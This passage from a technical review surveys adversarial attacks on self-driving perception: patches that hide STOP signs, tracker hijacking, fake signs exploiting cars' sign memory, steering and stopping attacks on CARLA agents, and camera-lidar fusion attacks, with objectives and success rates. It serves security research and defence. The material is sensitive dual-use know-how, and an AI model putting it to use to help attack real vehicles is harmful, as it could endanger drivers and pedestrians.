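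The paper reports that component-level success rose, in relative terms, by 33% over all distances and 122% within the critical range. In percentage points, the increases were about 18 overall (from 55.2% to 73.5%) and 38 in the critical range (from 31.2% to 69.2%). This fairly modest overall improvement in fooling the detector was enough to make the system-level attack, which had never worked before, succeed most of the time.

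SysAdv is a component attack because it optimizes against the detector's output and computes no gradients through the tracker, planner or controller. It needs only a few facts about the rest of the car, mainly its braking distance. The researchers didn't run an end-to-end attack, so their results can't show whether one would have done better.

The original attacks sometimes caused collisions too. Wang, Luo and colleagues also tested a published T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians from detectors. The unmodified pattern led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs, and SysAdv raised this to 82%. Collisions were again more common at higher speeds. With YOLO v5, the original pattern caused no collisions at 25 mph but caused them in 60% of runs at 35 mph.

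*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test by a different group, in which a simulated car began braking after detecting the sign in only three frames within a short window. The car always stopped safely for ordinary signs at 20 to 40 km/h. With a SysAdv patch on the sign, it missed more stops as its speed increased, including over half at 40 km/h in one variant.

A printed SysAdv patch looked less dangerous outdoors. When Wu, Guo and colleagues drove a camera towards a real sign, the patch had no effect between 20 and 12 m, but hid the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 m and in every frame between 8 and 4 m. A car doing 40 km/h can stop in about 10 m, so it would have had time to detect the sign before it needed to brake. The researchers think the camera couldn't capture the pattern in enough detail from further away.

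One version of their defence uses this gap. It normally runs a single detector, but if a tracked sign disappears for three frames, it switches on a group of randomly varied detectors to look for the sign. Outdoors, this reduced the attack's success rate to 5.8% of frames. The defence never switches them on if the patch hides the sign from the beginning, as an ideal SysAdv patch would, because there is no track to lose.

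### Using the detector to steer the tracker

SysAdv tries to keep the tracker from noticing the sign at all. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, instead make the tracker follow an object in the wrong direction. They call this tracker hijacking. Their attack exploits the way a common type of tracker predicts motion:

1. The tracker uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating position and velocity from noisy measurements, to predict where each object's box will be in the next frame.
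2. The attacker puts a patch on the back of a car. The patch makes the detector miss the real box and report a false one, shifted slightly to one side.
3. The false box still overlaps the prediction enough for the tracker to accept it as the same car. The tracker then infers that the car is moving sideways.
4. When the attack stops and the real box returns, the track has drifted too far away to match it.

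The attacker looks for the largest shift that the tracker will still accept. If M is the cost of matching a box to a track, δ the shift and λ the highest cost the tracker allows, the attacker maximises M(box + δ, track) while keeping it at or below λ. The false box must also overlap the patch, because a patch mainly affects detections close to it.

For video at 30 frames per second, Jia and colleagues cite settings of H = 6 and R = 60. The false track can therefore survive for two seconds after the attack ends, while the real car stays missing for 0.2 seconds. A parked car might seem to pull out in front of the victim and cause an emergency stop. A car ahead might seem to leave the lane, but a vehicle doing 30 mph travels less than 3 m in 0.2 seconds, so that error alone would probably cause a crash only at very close range.

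In contrast, an attack that only hides the car from the detector has to succeed for 60 frames in a row. Jia and colleagues calculate that this requires a success rate above 98% per frame. If misses were independent, even 98% would be too low, because the attack would last all 60 frames only about 30% of the time (0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.3).

Hijacking took two to three frames on average across 20 video clips. With three frames it succeeded nearly every time, while erasing the car for three frames succeeded at most 25% of the time. One frame was enough in 50% or 30% of cases, depending on how heavily the tracker weighted new measurements relative to its predictions.

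This is strong evidence that which detector error the attacker causes matters more than how many. The attacker computes gradients only through the detector, but runs the tracker at every step to decide where to place the false box. Tramèr and colleagues used a similar strategy when they matched features to break the generative classifier.

The tests were digital and used recorded video, and success meant only that the real car's box no longer matched an existing track, so they don't show how often a car would brake or crash. The researchers also hand-picked the 20 clips from a random sample of 100 to suit the two scenarios. A later attack, *ControlLoc* (2024), doesn't require knowing the tracking algorithm because it relies on the overlap threshold, which differs little between trackers.

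### Commercial cars that remember signs

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four commercial car models, trying 30 combinations of attack, surrogate detector, car and sign three times each. The overall success rate was low, but the results were consistent within each combination: the attack failed every time in 28 and succeeded every time in the other two. Both successful combinations hid the STOP sign from the same car. FTE, which had transferred between models 89.8% of the time in its original paper, didn't work on any of the cars.

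The researchers suspected that the cars keep detected signs in memory, so they showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. These cars apparently store a sign's location until they pass it, whereas a typical tracker discards it within about three seconds.

This kind of memory makes it hard to hide a sign and easy to fake one. Suppose the car has m separate chances to memorise a sign, and an attack succeeds at each with probability x, independently of the others. A hiding attack has to succeed every time, while a fake sign has to succeed only once:

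P(hide) = xᵐ,  P(fake) = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, hiding succeeds 3.1% of the time and faking 96.9%, although both attacks fool the detector equally often. Wang, Xie and colleagues also let the success rate vary with distance in their full metric. When they applied it to attacks made with full knowledge of the detector, RP₂'s success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, SIB's from 87.1% to 45.1% and FTE's from 47.5% to 5.2%.

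The attack is also less likely to succeed against a slower car, which has more chances to detect the sign. Suppose the detector can detect a sign from 30 m away and needs half a second to memorise it. A car doing 30 mph has about 4.5 chances, so an attack with x = 0.9 succeeds about 62% of the time. At 5 mph there are about 27 chances, and the success rate falls to 6%. For safety, the researchers drove the commercial cars at only 5 mph on the roof of a car park, so the same patches might succeed more often at normal road speeds.

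Memory probably isn't the main reason most attacks failed, though. The one car without it resisted every attack, and the one car that two attacks fooled had it. Perhaps the patches didn't transfer to most of the cars' unknown detectors. The tests can't separate these explanations. They also recorded only whether the car displayed the sign to the driver, not whether it braked.

### Fake signs and errors that grow

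If one success is enough, improving a fake sign may not be worth the effort. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested a design that nests a small pattern for short distances inside a larger one for long distances. It raised the average success rate per frame from under 70% to over 80%, but under the memory model, success rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

A fake sign still has to fool the detector at least once, and many fail to. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a closed-loop test in which a new method for generating fake STOP signs made the vehicle stop in every trial, while the older methods never did.

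Some driving systems respond only if the false sign stays in view. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) hid a STOP-sign pattern in a picture of a red camellia and put it on pedestrians' T-shirts in the CARLA simulator. They tested SimLingo, a driving agent that uses a language model to interpret the camera image. One pedestrian wearing the pattern never stopped the car in ten runs, even though the agent reported more STOP signs than pedestrians. Two pedestrians standing still, each wearing half of the pattern, also failed to stop the car. When they walked alongside the car and stayed in view, it stopped in five of ten runs.

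Movement clearly made a difference. Across all the tests with two pedestrians, including those with ordinary shirts or an unaltered camellia, the car stopped in 19 of 70 runs when the pedestrians walked and in none of 70 when they stood still. The effect of the adversarial pattern is less certain. The car stopped five times for the pattern, but it also stopped in three of ten runs for the unaltered camellia and in one of ten for ordinary shirts, so the difference could easily be luck.

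On the detector that Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues used to create the pattern, the pattern produced a false STOP sign 32.57% of the time, compared with 0.66% for the plain flower. But when two pedestrians walked beside the car, SimLingo reported about as many STOP signs for the plain flower as for the pattern, so the pattern's large advantage on the detector evidently didn't carry over to SimLingo.

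Later stages can also make a small error worse. In tracker hijacking, for example, a few wrong frames create a false track that lasts for seconds. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks, reports that Apollo and Autoware, an open-source driving system, are less likely to match a detection to a track if the object's type has changed. A patch that makes the detector switch between labels could therefore break the track without hiding the object. According to the survey, this usually requires less precise and less continuous control over the detector than hiding the object does.

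## Driving agents with controllers and rules: the CARLA Leaderboard tests

In the STOP-sign experiments, the tracker between the detector and the planner corrected errors. Many driving agents also have safeguards between the network's plan and the wheels. To see how much these safeguards matter, Wong and colleagues attacked the image model inside three agents from the CARLA Leaderboard competition and recorded how the simulated car drove. For the main tests, they left the agents' code, weights and settings unchanged.

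The agents were NEAT, TCP and Rails. NEAT's network predicts waypoints, and TCP's predicts both waypoints and direct driving commands. Rails sends its network's commands straight to the car. NEAT and TCP also receive GPS targets, which are points on the route that the car should pass through. Rails gets only the camera images and instructions such as "turn right".

### The attacker's access and objectives

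The attacker knows only the image model's weights. They can put a printed patch on a road, sign or building, but can't change it afterwards or tamper with the GPS or lidar. The patch can be conspicuous because nobody is supervising the car. The attacker also needs pictures of the location from the car's viewpoint. Wong and colleagues collected these by driving each agent through the location several times in the simulator, but a real attacker would probably have to film the road.

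The team wrote separate objectives for stopping and steering. If the network outputs a braking command b between 0 and 1, the stopping attack minimises 1 − b. If it outputs waypoints (xᵢ, yᵢ), measured from the car's current position, the attack minimises

A_stop = Σᵢ ‖(xᵢ, yᵢ)‖²

which pulls the car's planned positions back to where it already is. The steering attack minimises

A_steer = 0.1·(v − v\*)² + 50·(s − s\*)²

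where v and s are the speed and steering angle that the network predicts, and v\* and s\* are the values the attacker wants. For waypoints, the attack works out v from the length of the planned path and s from its direction. These are component attacks, since neither objective includes anything that happens after the network.

The search used AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with penalties for unprintable colours, noisy textures and patches that stand out. In each recorded image, the search drew the patch at the size and angle the camera would see, with random changes in colour and blur. CARLA's simulated daylight washed out the patches, so the researchers eventually turned off the simulator's lighting for them. Bright sun would still wash out a real poster, so the attacks may be less effective outdoors.

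### All three agents stopped, but none left its lane

The tests took place on a straight road and at a right turn in one simulated town. When no patch was present, all three agents drove through both locations without a violation.

Wong and colleagues tested the stopping attack on the straight road, and it stopped all three agents. TCP stopped in each of three runs. It drove on when the patch contained random noise, so an odd object on the road wasn't enough to stop it. It also drove on when the patch was optimised without the lighting correction.

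In the steering attack, the researchers tried to pull the car into the oncoming lane on the straight road and to make it miss the turn. The patches changed the network's aim angle, which is the direction of its waypoints, but the cars stayed in their lanes. The researchers then switched off the agents' GPS rules, which can replace the network's aim angle with the direction of the next GPS target. In another test, they overwrote the aim angle with a constant left turn to simulate an attacker with full control of that output.

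| Test | NEAT | TCP | Rails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping patch | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Steering patches | Stayed in lane | Stayed in lane | Not reported |
| Steering patches, GPS rule off | Stayed in lane | Left lane | – |
| Constant left turn, GPS rule on | Stayed in lane | Stayed in lane | – |
| Constant left turn, GPS rule off | Left lane | Left lane | – |

The constant left turn is the most informative test because it doesn't depend on how good the patch is. An attack could succeed completely against the network's aim angle without changing the car's path. There is no steering result for Rails, which would have been a natural comparison because it has no GPS rule.

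### How a GPS target overrules the network

NEAT's developers published the exact procedure that turns its waypoints into driving commands. According to Chitta, Prakash and Geiger (2021), in *Supplementary Material for NEAT*, the agent does the following at every time step:

1. It finds the waypoint closest to 4 m away and computes its direction, the aim angle α\*.
2. It computes the direction of the next GPS target, the backup angle α_b.
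3. If the two angles differ by more than 0.2, or if α_b is smaller than α\*, it discards α\* and uses α_b.
4. It passes the chosen angle to a PID controller, which sets the steering.
5. It computes the desired speed from the spacing of the waypoints. It brakes fully if the network has detected a red light, if the desired speed is below 0.4, or if the car is going clearly faster than the desired speed.
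6. Otherwise, another PID controller sets the throttle.

If the angles are in radians, the tolerance of 0.2 is about 11 degrees. Suppose the road is straight and the next target is directly ahead, so α_b = 0, and a patch makes the network output an angle 0.35 to the left. The difference exceeds 0.2, so the agent discards the network's angle and drives straight.

A subtler patch might make the network aim only 0.15 to the left. This passes the 0.2 test, so the car starts to drift. Once the car is 1 m left of the lane's centre, a target 15 m ahead lies about 0.07 to the right. The two angles now differ by almost 0.22, so the rule takes over and steers the car back. The other condition in step 3 is stricter, and on a straight road it rejects even small deviations to at least one side.

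Wong and colleagues checked the competition's routes and found that TCP's GPS rule alone makes a steering attack impossible at 30% or more of the locations in the town. An attacker who knew the rule could look for a vulnerable location among the rest and choose a target angle s\* within the rule's tolerance. The attacker would need only modest knowledge of the system, comparable to the braking distance used in SysAdv. Nobody seems to have tried such an attack on these agents.

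An end-to-end gradient attack wouldn't easily find this approach by itself, because the gradient through the network's angle is zero while the rule discards that angle.

GPS targets also help the network itself. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) trained one version of the Transfuser agent with GPS targets and another with only simple instructions. The version with targets completed 84% of its routes on average and never strayed far from them. The other completed 56% and strayed 0.86 times per kilometre. The targets lie in the centre of the lane, about 30 m apart, and a network in an unfamiliar situation tends to steer towards the nearest one.

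Steering straight for the next target can also cause accidents when the target is around a bend, because the car cuts the corner. Jaeger and colleagues show TCP and Transfuser driving into the oncoming lane this way without any attack. A rule that steers towards the same target could presumably make the same mistake, so an attack might be more effective near bends.

### A PID controller delays a false angle

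Wong and colleagues suggest that the PID controller probably kept NEAT turning right even with its GPS rule off. The controller sums 0.75 times the current angle, 0.75 times the average angle over the last 40 frames, and 0.3 times a term that responds to how fast the angle is changing.

Suppose a car is driving straight and the network suddenly starts outputting a false angle a. Ignoring the last term, the steering command is about 0.77a in the first frame and rises to 1.5a after 40 frames, or two seconds at 20 frames per second. A brief error therefore has about half the effect of a lasting one. If the car is turning right when the patch takes effect, the average still includes the earlier angles, so the car keeps turning right for a while.

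This delays a false angle but doesn't block it, as the constant left turn showed. A simpler possible explanation for NEAT's behaviour is that the component attack was too weak. The patch only weakened the right turn that the network predicted, so a controller following that prediction would still turn right.

### Why false stops get through

A GPS target gives the agent a direction but no speed. If a patch moves NEAT's waypoints back towards the car, the desired speed falls below 0.4 and the car brakes fully, with no later step to check whether the car should have kept going.

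An attacker can stop TCP even more easily than steer it. *Trajectory-guided Control Prediction for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2022) explains that the competition version combines two branches of TCP's network, one that predicts waypoints and one that predicts commands directly. This version averages their steering on straight roads, uses only the command branch's steering in turns, and always takes the higher of the two braking values. An attacker can therefore stop the car by fooling either branch into braking. Fooling only the waypoint branch has half its usual effect on the steering on a straight road, and none once the agent has recognised that it is in a turn.

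This design makes sense because braking for no reason is usually less dangerous than failing to brake. A rule that cancelled false stops would sometimes cancel necessary ones too. Remembering signs also makes fake STOP signs more effective, because the car has to be fooled only once.

The closed loop probably also helps the stopping attacks. A stopped car keeps seeing the patch from the same position, so the patch can keep it stopped. Once a car starts to turn, it sees the patch from new angles and may lose sight of it, so the steering search concentrated on the early frames and added later parts of the route as the patch improved. Patch size can't explain why stopping worked better, because the steering attacks used two patches of 6 m² each and the stopping attacks used a single 4 m² patch.

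### Disturbed cameras and dense traffic

A later study seems to show much less protection. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reduced the driving scores of two other CARLA agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, by up to 99% without using their weights or querying them. The attacks changed only the camera images, although both agents also use lidar and receive GPS targets.

The researchers simulated two kinds of hardware interference: blur from sound waves that disturb the camera's stabiliser, and coloured stripes from electromagnetic signals. They also tested a digital perturbation that makes object detectors see ghost objects. They disturbed every frame, every 4th frame or every 11th frame, at 20 frames per second, while the agent drove a busy 1,130 m route.

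The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. One collision with another vehicle lowers a perfect score from 100 to 60. The table gives the scores for the strongest version of each attack.

| Agent and attack | No attack | Every frame | Every 4th frame | Every 11th frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
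| Transfuser, blur | 100 | 0.1 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
| Transfuser, ghost objects | 100 | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60.0 |
| Transfuser, stripes | 100 | 0.3 | 100 | 21.6 |
| Interfuser, blur | 74.2 | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70.0 |
| Interfuser, ghost objects | 74.2 | 50.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
| Interfuser, stripes | 74.2 | 60.0 | 12.6 | 100 |

The violations behind these scores fit the earlier results better than the scores suggest. The 36 attacked runs, counting the weaker versions, included 64 collisions and 16 red-light violations, but the car drove outside its lanes in only three runs. GPS targets still mark the route when the cameras fail, but they don't show pedestrians or red lights.

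The evidence that the intermittent attacks work is weaker than the low scores suggest. Each score appears to come from a single run, and the results are erratic. Transfuser drove perfectly with strong stripes on every 4th frame but had three collisions with stripes on every 11th. Interfuser ran out of time in its run without an attack, so it scored higher under three of the attacks.

Transfuser crashes fairly often even without an attack. In the competition results that Wu, Yan and colleagues list, it hit other vehicles about 0.8 times per kilometre, or roughly once on a route of this length. The comparison is rough because the roads were different, but a single collision is poor evidence that an attack worked. The six Transfuser runs with every 11th frame disturbed had 11 collisions in total, about twice the rate without an attack. Blurring every frame caused 11 collisions in one run, which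 is much harder to explain by chance.

Interfuser had 13 collisions in its 18 attacked runs, compared with Transfuser's 51. Sahu and colleagues credit Interfuser's safety controller, which limits the car's commands using the network's predictions about nearby objects and traffic rules. But they didn't test Interfuser with this controller switched off, and the two agents differ in other ways.

Interfuser also ran 12 red lights, compared with Transfuser's 4. Its safety controller gets its traffic light information from the network, so if the disturbed images make the network miss a red light, the controller can't correct the mistake. NEAT's GPS rule has an advantage here because it uses information that the patch can't change.

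### Robot cars with no backup

The small robot cars that Nguyen and colleagues attacked are at the opposite extreme because they have nothing to check the network's steering against. The network picks a target point on the road ahead, and a proportional controller (a PID controller without the integral and derivative terms) turns the point's horizontal position into a steering command. The car has no GPS target to use instead and doesn't average over past frames.

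The researchers ran ten trials of each attack and measured how far the steering command moved from its normal average. Normal driving gave a deviation of 0.018. A single-step gradient attack raised it to 0.27 and PGD to 0.42. Fake lane lines projected onto the road also raised it to 0.27, without access to the car's software.

The 68.5% drop in frame rate under PGD probably explains little of the change in steering. When the researchers delayed or dropped frames to cut the frame rate by about 75%, the deviation stayed below 0.09.

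The perturbations were very strong, however. The limit of 1 in the network's normalised units equals about 57 on the 0–255 colour scale, seven times the usual 8. PGD started from random noise within that limit and took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move each value by at most 0.1. Most of the perturbation was therefore random noise, and the result provides little evidence of how well a carefully optimised attack would work.

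One test in Nguyen and colleagues' robot-car study closely resembles the constant left turn in CARLA. They overwrote the network's output before it reached the controller, and the average deviation was 0.72, although it varied widely between trials. Built-in safety limits intervened in only 1.8% of trials. NEAT and TCP were given a false angle at the same point but stayed in their lanes because of the GPS rule. The robot-car study recorded steering commands but not lane departures or collisions, so the comparison covers only how the cars responded to the false output.

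Interfuser spent 45% of its drive outside its lanes when every frame was blurred, even though it received GPS targets. Attacks on the planned path can also succeed against newer systems. *ReasonBreak* (2026) reports closed-loop success rates of 72% for attacks on the trajectories of Alpamayo 1 and 48% for Alpamayo 1.5, two driving models that also generate written reasoning. These attacks succeeded more often than attacks on the reasoning of Alpamayo 1, and at least as often as attacks on the reasoning of Alpamayo 1.5.

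## Camera-only attacks on detectors that also use lidar

Many self-driving cars carry a lidar as well as cameras. These sensors work in parallel, so one can in principle make up for another's mistake, whereas a stage in a chain may receive only the wrong output of the stage before it. A lidar produces a cloud of 3D points by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. A printed patch hardly changes that cloud because it is flat, so a pedestrian whom the patch hides from the camera should still show up in the lidar data.

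Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, state the assumption behind this design, which is that some way of combining the sensors gives the right answer as long as one of them is not attacked. That is true, but the detector in a particular car may not combine them that way, because developers usually train detectors on ordinary data, where the two sensors rarely contradict each other.

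### How a detector combines camera and lidar

In decision-level fusion, a separate network processes each sensor's data and produces a list of objects, and hand-written rules then merge the lists. Apollo and Autoware work this way. If the rule keeps every object that either network finds, a patch that fools only the camera network can't hide anything the lidar network detects, but it can add fake objects. If the rule keeps only objects that both networks find, it's easy to hide an object with such a patch but hard to add a fake one.

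Most recent detectors use feature-level fusion instead, because it is more accurate. One network turns the images into numerical features, another does so for the lidar points, and the detector merges the two sets before detecting objects. Many designs place both sets on a bird's-eye-view grid, a map of the surroundings seen from above, before merging them. A final network takes the merged features and outputs 3D boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1.

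Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, use a simplified network to show how a camera error spreads. If aⱼ are the camera features and bₖ the lidar features, each fused feature is a weighted sum:

cᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·aⱼ + Σₖ vᵢₖ·bₖ

A patch that changes the camera feature a₁ by Δ changes each fused feature cᵢ by wᵢ₁·Δ, where wᵢ₁ is the weight on a₁. The lidar features are still correct, but the later layers receive only the fused features, and every fused feature with a nonzero wᵢ₁ is now wrong.

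A low weight on the camera limits the damage only if Δ, the change in the camera's score, is also limited. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an object's score is 0.2a + 0.8b, where a comes from the camera, b comes from the lidar, and both are 1 for a visible pedestrian. If the camera goes blank and a drops to 0, the score is still 0.8. But if a patch pushes a to −3, the score falls to 0.2, below the 0.3 that Cheng and colleagues require for a valid detection. A rule that combines two confidence scores doesn't have this problem, because a confidence can't fall below zero.

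### Finding out where a patch will work

Cheng and colleagues attacked through the camera because anyone can print a patch, even though lidar contributes much more to 3D detection. The DeepInteraction detector had a mean average precision (mAP, the average precision averaged over object types) of 0.692 when trained on lidar alone and 0.699 with cameras added.

The attack lowers the fused detector's scores using gradients computed through the whole detector, including the fusion step. It attacks only one component of the car's system, because its objective leaves out everything after detection. Within the detector, the search is end-to-end, though the attacker can change only the camera input.

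The first step is to find out which parts of the image the detector is sensitive to. The researchers optimise a perturbation p together with a mask M, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each small area of the image x:

x′ = x·(1 − M) + p·M

The loss is the mean squared score of the detected objects, which falls as objects are hidden, plus the mean squared value of the mask, which falls as less of the image is changed. After 2,000 iterations, the mask has high values only where changes to the image greatly lower the detection scores.

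If the mask is on average more than three times as bright on objects as on the background, the researchers call the detector object-sensitive, and the patch has to go on the object it should hide. Otherwise they call the detector globally sensitive, and a patch on the road can hide nearby objects, including ones that arrive after the attacker makes the patch. Classifying a detector took about 12 hours on one graphics card, and making a patch took another three hours.

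### How far detection fell

The road patch measured 2 m by 2.5 m and lay 7 m in front of a car waiting at a traffic light. The object patch was 1 m square and covered about a ninth of the back of a vehicle ahead. Each test used one clip from nuScenes, a dataset of real drives recorded with six cameras and a roof-mounted lidar. The researchers optimised the patch on the first half of the clip and tested it on the second.

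| Detector | Road patch: mAP before and after | Object patch: target's score before and after |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 → 0.353 | 0.712 → 0.168 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 → 0.553 | 0.714 → 0.219 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 → 0.759 | 0.655 → 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 → 0.808 | 0.658 → 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 → 0.862 | 0.894 → 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 → 0.716 | 0.734 → 0.177 |
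| BEVFormer (cameras only) | 0.519 → 0.514 | 0.955 → 0.095 |

The object patch worked on every detector, and lidar gave the target little protection. The target's score fell by 90% on the camera-only detector and by 69% to 89% on the six fusion models. The patch barely affected other objects in the scene.

The road patch worked only on the two BEVFusion models, which Cheng and colleagues had used the masks to classify as globally sensitive. The cause seems to be the image network rather than the fusion step. Both models process images with a Swin transformer, in which distant parts of an image can influence each other, while most of the other models use ResNet, whose small filters work more locally. When the researchers retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a ResNet, its sensitive areas shrank towards the objects.

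The road patch works only at short range. A larger, 3 m by 5 m version reduced BEVFusion-PKU's mAP by 59% at 9 m but by only 0.3% at 10 m. A fast car has to detect an obstacle from further away than that to stop in time, so the road patch mainly endangers stationary or slow-moving cars. The object patch has a longer range. In simulation, a 1 m patch cut the target's score on DeepInteraction by 78% at 15 m, although a half-metre patch had almost no effect at that distance.

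Cheng and colleagues tested a printed road patch by photographing three people standing where pedestrians had stood in a nuScenes recording and combining the photographs with the original lidar data. The patch lowered the pedestrians' average score from 0.672 to 0.217. They didn't test whether a car would hit anyone, partly because the open-source driving systems they could have used rely on decision-level fusion. A tracker might also have filled in some of the missed detections.

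### One object that fools both sensors

Cao and colleagues had earlier attacked both sensors at once with a 3D-printed object. Changing an object's shape moves its lidar points and alters how it looks to the camera. Their attack starts from an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and uses PGD to move each point on its surface by up to 2 cm in each direction.

Apollo's lidar network works with statistics such as the number of points in each cell of a grid. These statistics have no useful gradient, because a point is either inside a cell or outside it. The researchers therefore replaced the yes-or-no test with a steep but smooth function. The search then succeeded in all 100 test scenes for the cone, while a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients, succeeded in 9% despite trying twice as many shapes.

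An attack counted as successful only if the camera network and the lidar network both missed the object, so no rule for merging their outputs could have recovered it. Attacks succeeded 91% to 100% of the time across three types of object and four combinations of networks. In a closed-loop simulation, a car driven by Apollo hit the adversarial cone in all 100 runs and never hit an ordinary one. These collisions are much better evidence of a system-level effect than a drop in detection scores.

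But the physical attack is harder. Printing a one-metre cone requires an industrial 3D printer, so the researchers printed one at less than a sixth of full size and put it on a paper road. Both networks missed it at 18 of 20 positions. Their only full-scale test used a 75 cm cube and a real car's lidar, but no camera. The lidar network detected the cube in 1 of 108 frames and a plain box of the same size in 84 of 99.

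In *Agent-OBJ*, a more recent attack that needs no gradients, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly edit the text description of a computer-generated pedestrian, guided only by the detectors' confidence scores. They tested the figures digitally on a camera-lidar detector and a separate camera-only detector.

| Objective of the search | Missed by camera-only detector | Missed by fusion detector | Missed by both |
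|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary generated pedestrian) | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Camera-only detector | 78% | 23% | 20.3% |
| Fusion detector | 15% | 87% | 13.7% |
| Both detectors | 68% | 96% | 64% |

Fooling the separate camera detector had almost no effect on the fusion detector, so an attacker who can't query the fusion detector can't count on a camera attack transferring to it. In the last two rows, a search again missed a stronger attack. The search aimed only at the fusion detector fooled it less often than the search aimed at both detectors, although both searches could choose from the same descriptions.

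### The weight on each sensor

*AdvMTO* (Cui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much the fusion design matters. The researchers inserted a digital traffic cone into nuScenes recordings and optimised its colours and shape separately for each detector. They then showed the altered cone to one sensor and the ordinary one to the other. The table gives the detector's average score for the cone.

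| Altered cone shown to | DeepInteraction | BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sensor | 0.543 | 0.443 |
| Camera only | 0.049 | 0.372 |
| Lidar only | 0.366 | 0.241 |
| Both | 0.017 | 0.180 |

DeepInteraction is far more vulnerable through its camera, and BEVFusion through its lidar. An attack that altered only the colours hid the cone from DeepInteraction in every placement it had previously detected, but from BEVFusion in only 22.89%. An evaluator who tested BEVFusion with colour changes alone would have thought it fairly robust.

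Cheng and colleagues did hide a vehicle from the MIT version of BEVFusion, the one used here, so its resistance has limits. Their patch could use any colours, covered a square metre and only had to work on one vehicle in one clip. Cui and colleagues limited the colour changes and used a small cone that had to work in many places. They also used a different loss for each detector, so some of the difference between the two detectors' results may come from how each attack was optimised.

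Switching off a detector's camera is a poor guide to how the detector will respond to an adversarial camera image, because such an image adds false information rather than just removing information. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested several detectors without any camera images in *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion*. DeepInteraction's mAP fell from 69.9% to 53.9%, and two versions of BEVFusion fell from about 68% to 56.2% and 58.8%. These losses are fairly similar, but the two designs responded very differently to Cui and colleagues' camera attack.

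Another detector, DAL, seems to resist camera attacks quite well. In *Probing Vulnerabilities of Vision-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Yang, Wang and colleagues attacked it in simulated scenes. Its mAP was 0.20 for cars and 0.13 for pedestrians under a camera-only attack, and zero for both when they attacked the lidar too. They give no score for DAL without an attack, so the size of the drop is unknown. But a similar attack reduced a camera-only detector's mAP to zero, which suggests that the lidar kept DAL working.

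The weight given to each sensor also depends on the task. In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) delayed one sensor's data so that the system combined it with newer data from the other. Delaying the lidar by one frame reduced detection mAP for cars by up to 88.5%. A tracking model depended more on the camera, and a three-frame camera delay cut its accuracy for cars by 73%. A patch that barely affects detection could therefore still disrupt a tracker that uses the images directly.

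### Disagreement and recovery

A detector could check whether its sensors agree before relying on them. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) describes a fusion method that uses consistency between sources, and reports better robustness to an attack on any one source with no loss of accuracy on ordinary data. An alarm that only signals disagreement is less useful because, as Cheng and colleagues point out, it can leave unclear which sensor is wrong. If the car brakes whenever the sensors disagree, an attacker can stop it with a patch that fools only the camera.

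Agreement between the camera and lidar doesn't guarantee that an object is real. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan (2026) inserted a false object into the camera image and a matching cluster of points into the lidar data. This fooled the detector in 85.5% of cases across 400 recorded scenes. Khan simulated the attack's effects on the sensor data and didn't build the hardware that a real attack would need. The delay attack also passes many consistency checks, because its data are genuine and only slightly out of date.

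Once a system flags the camera as unreliable, it must detect the object without camera data. Park and colleagues' detector has one decoder for camera features, one for lidar features and one for both. A small network called a router chooses a decoder for each possible object. The researchers trained the router by removing one sensor at a time. Without cameras, the detector's mAP was 1.9 percentage points higher than that of CMT, a strong earlier model. *SARFusion* (2026) also chooses between camera, lidar and fused branches for each object.

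Park and colleagues tested missing and degraded data, not adversarial patches. Their router also takes camera features as input, so an attacker could optimise a patch that hides the object and keeps the router from selecting the lidar decoder. Someone would have to run that adaptive attack to measure how much protection the extra decoder gives.

Lidar can replace the camera only for objects that can be recognised by their shape. It measures the outline of a pedestrian or a parked car well, but captures little of an object's colour or texture. It may detect a plate on a pole, but it is much less useful for reading the word STOP or telling whether a traffic light is red.

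## Attacking several parts at once: driving networks and model cascades

Cao and colleagues had to fool the camera and the lidar together, because either sensor alone could have found the object. Parts that run in sequence can also correct each other's errors, so some attackers target several at once. Researchers have compared these joint attacks with narrower ones on driving networks whose modules are trained together, and on model cascades, in which a cheap language model answers first and a stronger one takes over when needed.

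### UniAD and VAD

UniAD is a driving network with five modules. A tracking module follows the surrounding road users, and a mapping module finds lanes and crossings. A motion module uses their outputs to predict where those road users and the car itself will go. An occupancy module predicts which areas of ground will be occupied, and a planning module outputs the car's path for the next few seconds. The modules pass each other learned features rather than lists of objects.

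Each module has its own task and its own loss, and training minimises the sum:

L_total = L_track + L_map + L_motion + L_occ + L_plan

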